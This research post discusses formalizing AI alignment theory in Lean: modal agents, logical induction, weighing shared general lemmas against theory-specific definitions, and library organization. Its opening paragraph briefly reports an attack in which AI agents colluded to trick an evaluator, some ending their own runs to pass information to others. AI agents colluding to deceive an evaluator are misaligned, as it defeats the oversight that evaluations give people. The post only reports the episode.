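Interest returned in 2026, when Berns formalized the original modal agents and Duclaux and colleagues formalized the version with limits on proof length. They say their interest came partly from reports on the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some of those agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for each agent on its own. Logical induction, the theory the commenter preferred, still seems to have no formal definition in Lean.

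The commenter was therefore wrong about how long people would stay interested, but partly right about the definitions. If someone had formalized modal agents in 2017, Berns could have used the definitions, but Duclaux and colleagues would have needed new ones that track the length of proofs. Someone would also have had to convert the code from Lean 3. The general parts, such as Löb's theorem and the laws of provability, would have been useful to more people.

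The formula can account for this risk. Suppose researchers keep using a definition with probability p, and stop maintaining it if they abandon it. In the example, the logical inductor's value becomes 4.2 × p, which is above the 2.2 for Brouwer's theorem when p is more than about 0.52. If researchers are as likely to drop the definition as to keep it, its value is slightly lower than the theorem's.

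A change in the theory doesn't always make earlier work useless. When Duclaux and colleagues extended their framework to programs with partial information, they added three ways of building programs to the seven they already had. They used the old results to prove the new ones, and the extension makes up less than a tenth of the project.

### The people who can judge definitions

A third argument is that alignment specialists should spend their time only on alignment definitions, since few others can judge them. Such judgment can be scarce, as it was for Garg's *EconCSLib*. Between June and July 2026, the number of definitions and statements for people to review rose from 293 to 865, but the number reviewed stayed at ten.

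Experience with the other library also supports a division of labour. Bei and colleagues found AI tools very effective at writing short proofs and at repairing proofs after a definition changed. The tools were less reliable at choosing definitions, and sometimes wrote statements that missed the intended meaning or that later work couldn't reuse. The work went best when a researcher specified the mathematical object and checked the formal statement, and AI did most of the rest.

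But to judge a definition, a specialist has to read it and also choose examples and theorems that would expose it if it were bad, as Li's continuity axiom shows, though AI can write most of the proofs.

Alignment specialists may also have to work on the general mathematics. They know which version of a theorem their theory needs, such as the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem for reflective oracles. If nobody outside alignment wants a niche result formalized, they may be the only people who will start the work. They can leave much of the proof to AI, but someone still has to specify the result and check that it is stated correctly.

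Writing down open problems is one way to use specialists' time well. Bei and colleagues' library includes formal statements of unsolved problems, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean checks that each statement uses the library's definitions properly. If nobody knows whether a claim is true, the statement has this form:

```
theorem open_problem : answer(sorry) ↔ claim := by
  sorry
```

A person or an AI prover solves the problem by replacing the first `sorry` with "true" or "false" and the second with a proof. An alignment specialist could use this format to ask whether DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot for all large k, without proving anything. Bei and colleagues hope that researchers will prove special cases using the same definitions, so that partial results can be combined. This would suit alignment theory, which has many open questions and few people to work on them.

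### Starting from an alignment theorem

A project can also combine the two kinds of work:

1. Write the alignment definitions and state the main theorem.
2. Prove the theorem, with any missing general results as explicit assumptions.
3. For each assumption, find out whether someone else is working on it. Then wait for their result, prove it, or look for a way around it.
4. Separate the general lemmas from the alignment definitions, and restate them so that others can use them.

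This method ensures that any general work helps with at least one alignment theorem. Duclaux and colleagues followed the first three steps but have not separated the bound on proof lengths from the game theory.

The method also reduces the extra work needed to contribute general results, because the project has to prove some version of them anyway. Suppose a logical induction project proves Brouwer's theorem for its own use. With the invented numbers, the three remaining projects could each save three weeks. Sharing the theorem is then worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.2 = 1.6 weeks, so generalizing and submitting it is worthwhile if the extra work takes less time than that. For a specialist result with a = 0.2, the limit is seven weeks.

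Garg's library, since renamed *AppliedModelingLib* and extended to other applied mathematics, is organized in this way. One part contains shared tools, and another has a folder for each paper with that paper's notation and theorem numbers. AI agents have instructions to move a lemma into the shared part only when a second paper is likely to need it, so they don't generalize hundreds of lemmas that nobody will use again.

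Bei and colleagues work in the opposite order, starting with the shared definitions. They keep these definitions free of assumptions that only some theorems need. For example, their definition of a game contains only the players' possible strategies and payoffs, and they assume finitely many strategies only in the theorems that need this condition. A library for logical induction could similarly define a market and a trader without requiring traders to be efficient, and add that requirement only where a theorem needs it.

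They warn that a reusable library takes much more work than a single result, because later proofs depend on every choice of definition. Starting with one paper reduces the risk of writing definitions that nobody needs, but those definitions may fit the next paper badly. The two projects could help each other. Garg's papers show which concepts researchers use, and Bei and colleagues' library could supply better definitions of them.

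### Reuse inside one repository

Garg lists which papers import each shared component directly:

| Shared component | Lines of Lean | Papers that import it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and random processes | 76,470 | 14 |
| Finite mathematics and graphs | 15,941 | 12 |
| Optimization and complexity | 5,371 | 12 |
| Voting and fair division | 23,773 | 7 |
| Ratings and recommendations | 3,186 | 5 |
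| Matching and admissions | 3,924 | 4 |
| Auctions | 12,881 | 3 |
| Online algorithms | 4,374 | 2 |

All but one of the 24 papers in the repository import at least one shared component. The three components of general mathematics each have at least 12 users, while the more specialized ones have between two and seven. This supports the assumption in the example that a general result has more later users than a definition from one theory. But a paper counts as a user even if it uses only one lemma from a component, so these counts don't measure how much effort the shared code saves.

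The shared part has about 146,000 lines and the paper folders have 986,000, so most of the code is still specific to individual papers. An alignment project would probably also have a small shared part and a large amount of code that only its own theorems use.

All these papers are in one repository, and Garg wrote 14 of the 20 fully formalized ones with various co-authors. The table therefore doesn't show whether other projects will use the shared code, and Garg is unsure what role such libraries will play. Garg also thinks human-curated libraries are unlikely to accept the shared code, because nobody has checked its intermediate definitions. An alignment project that wants others to use its general lemmas would therefore have to do more than put them in a separate folder. It could prepare the best ones for Mathlib and send other foundational results to Tau Ceti.
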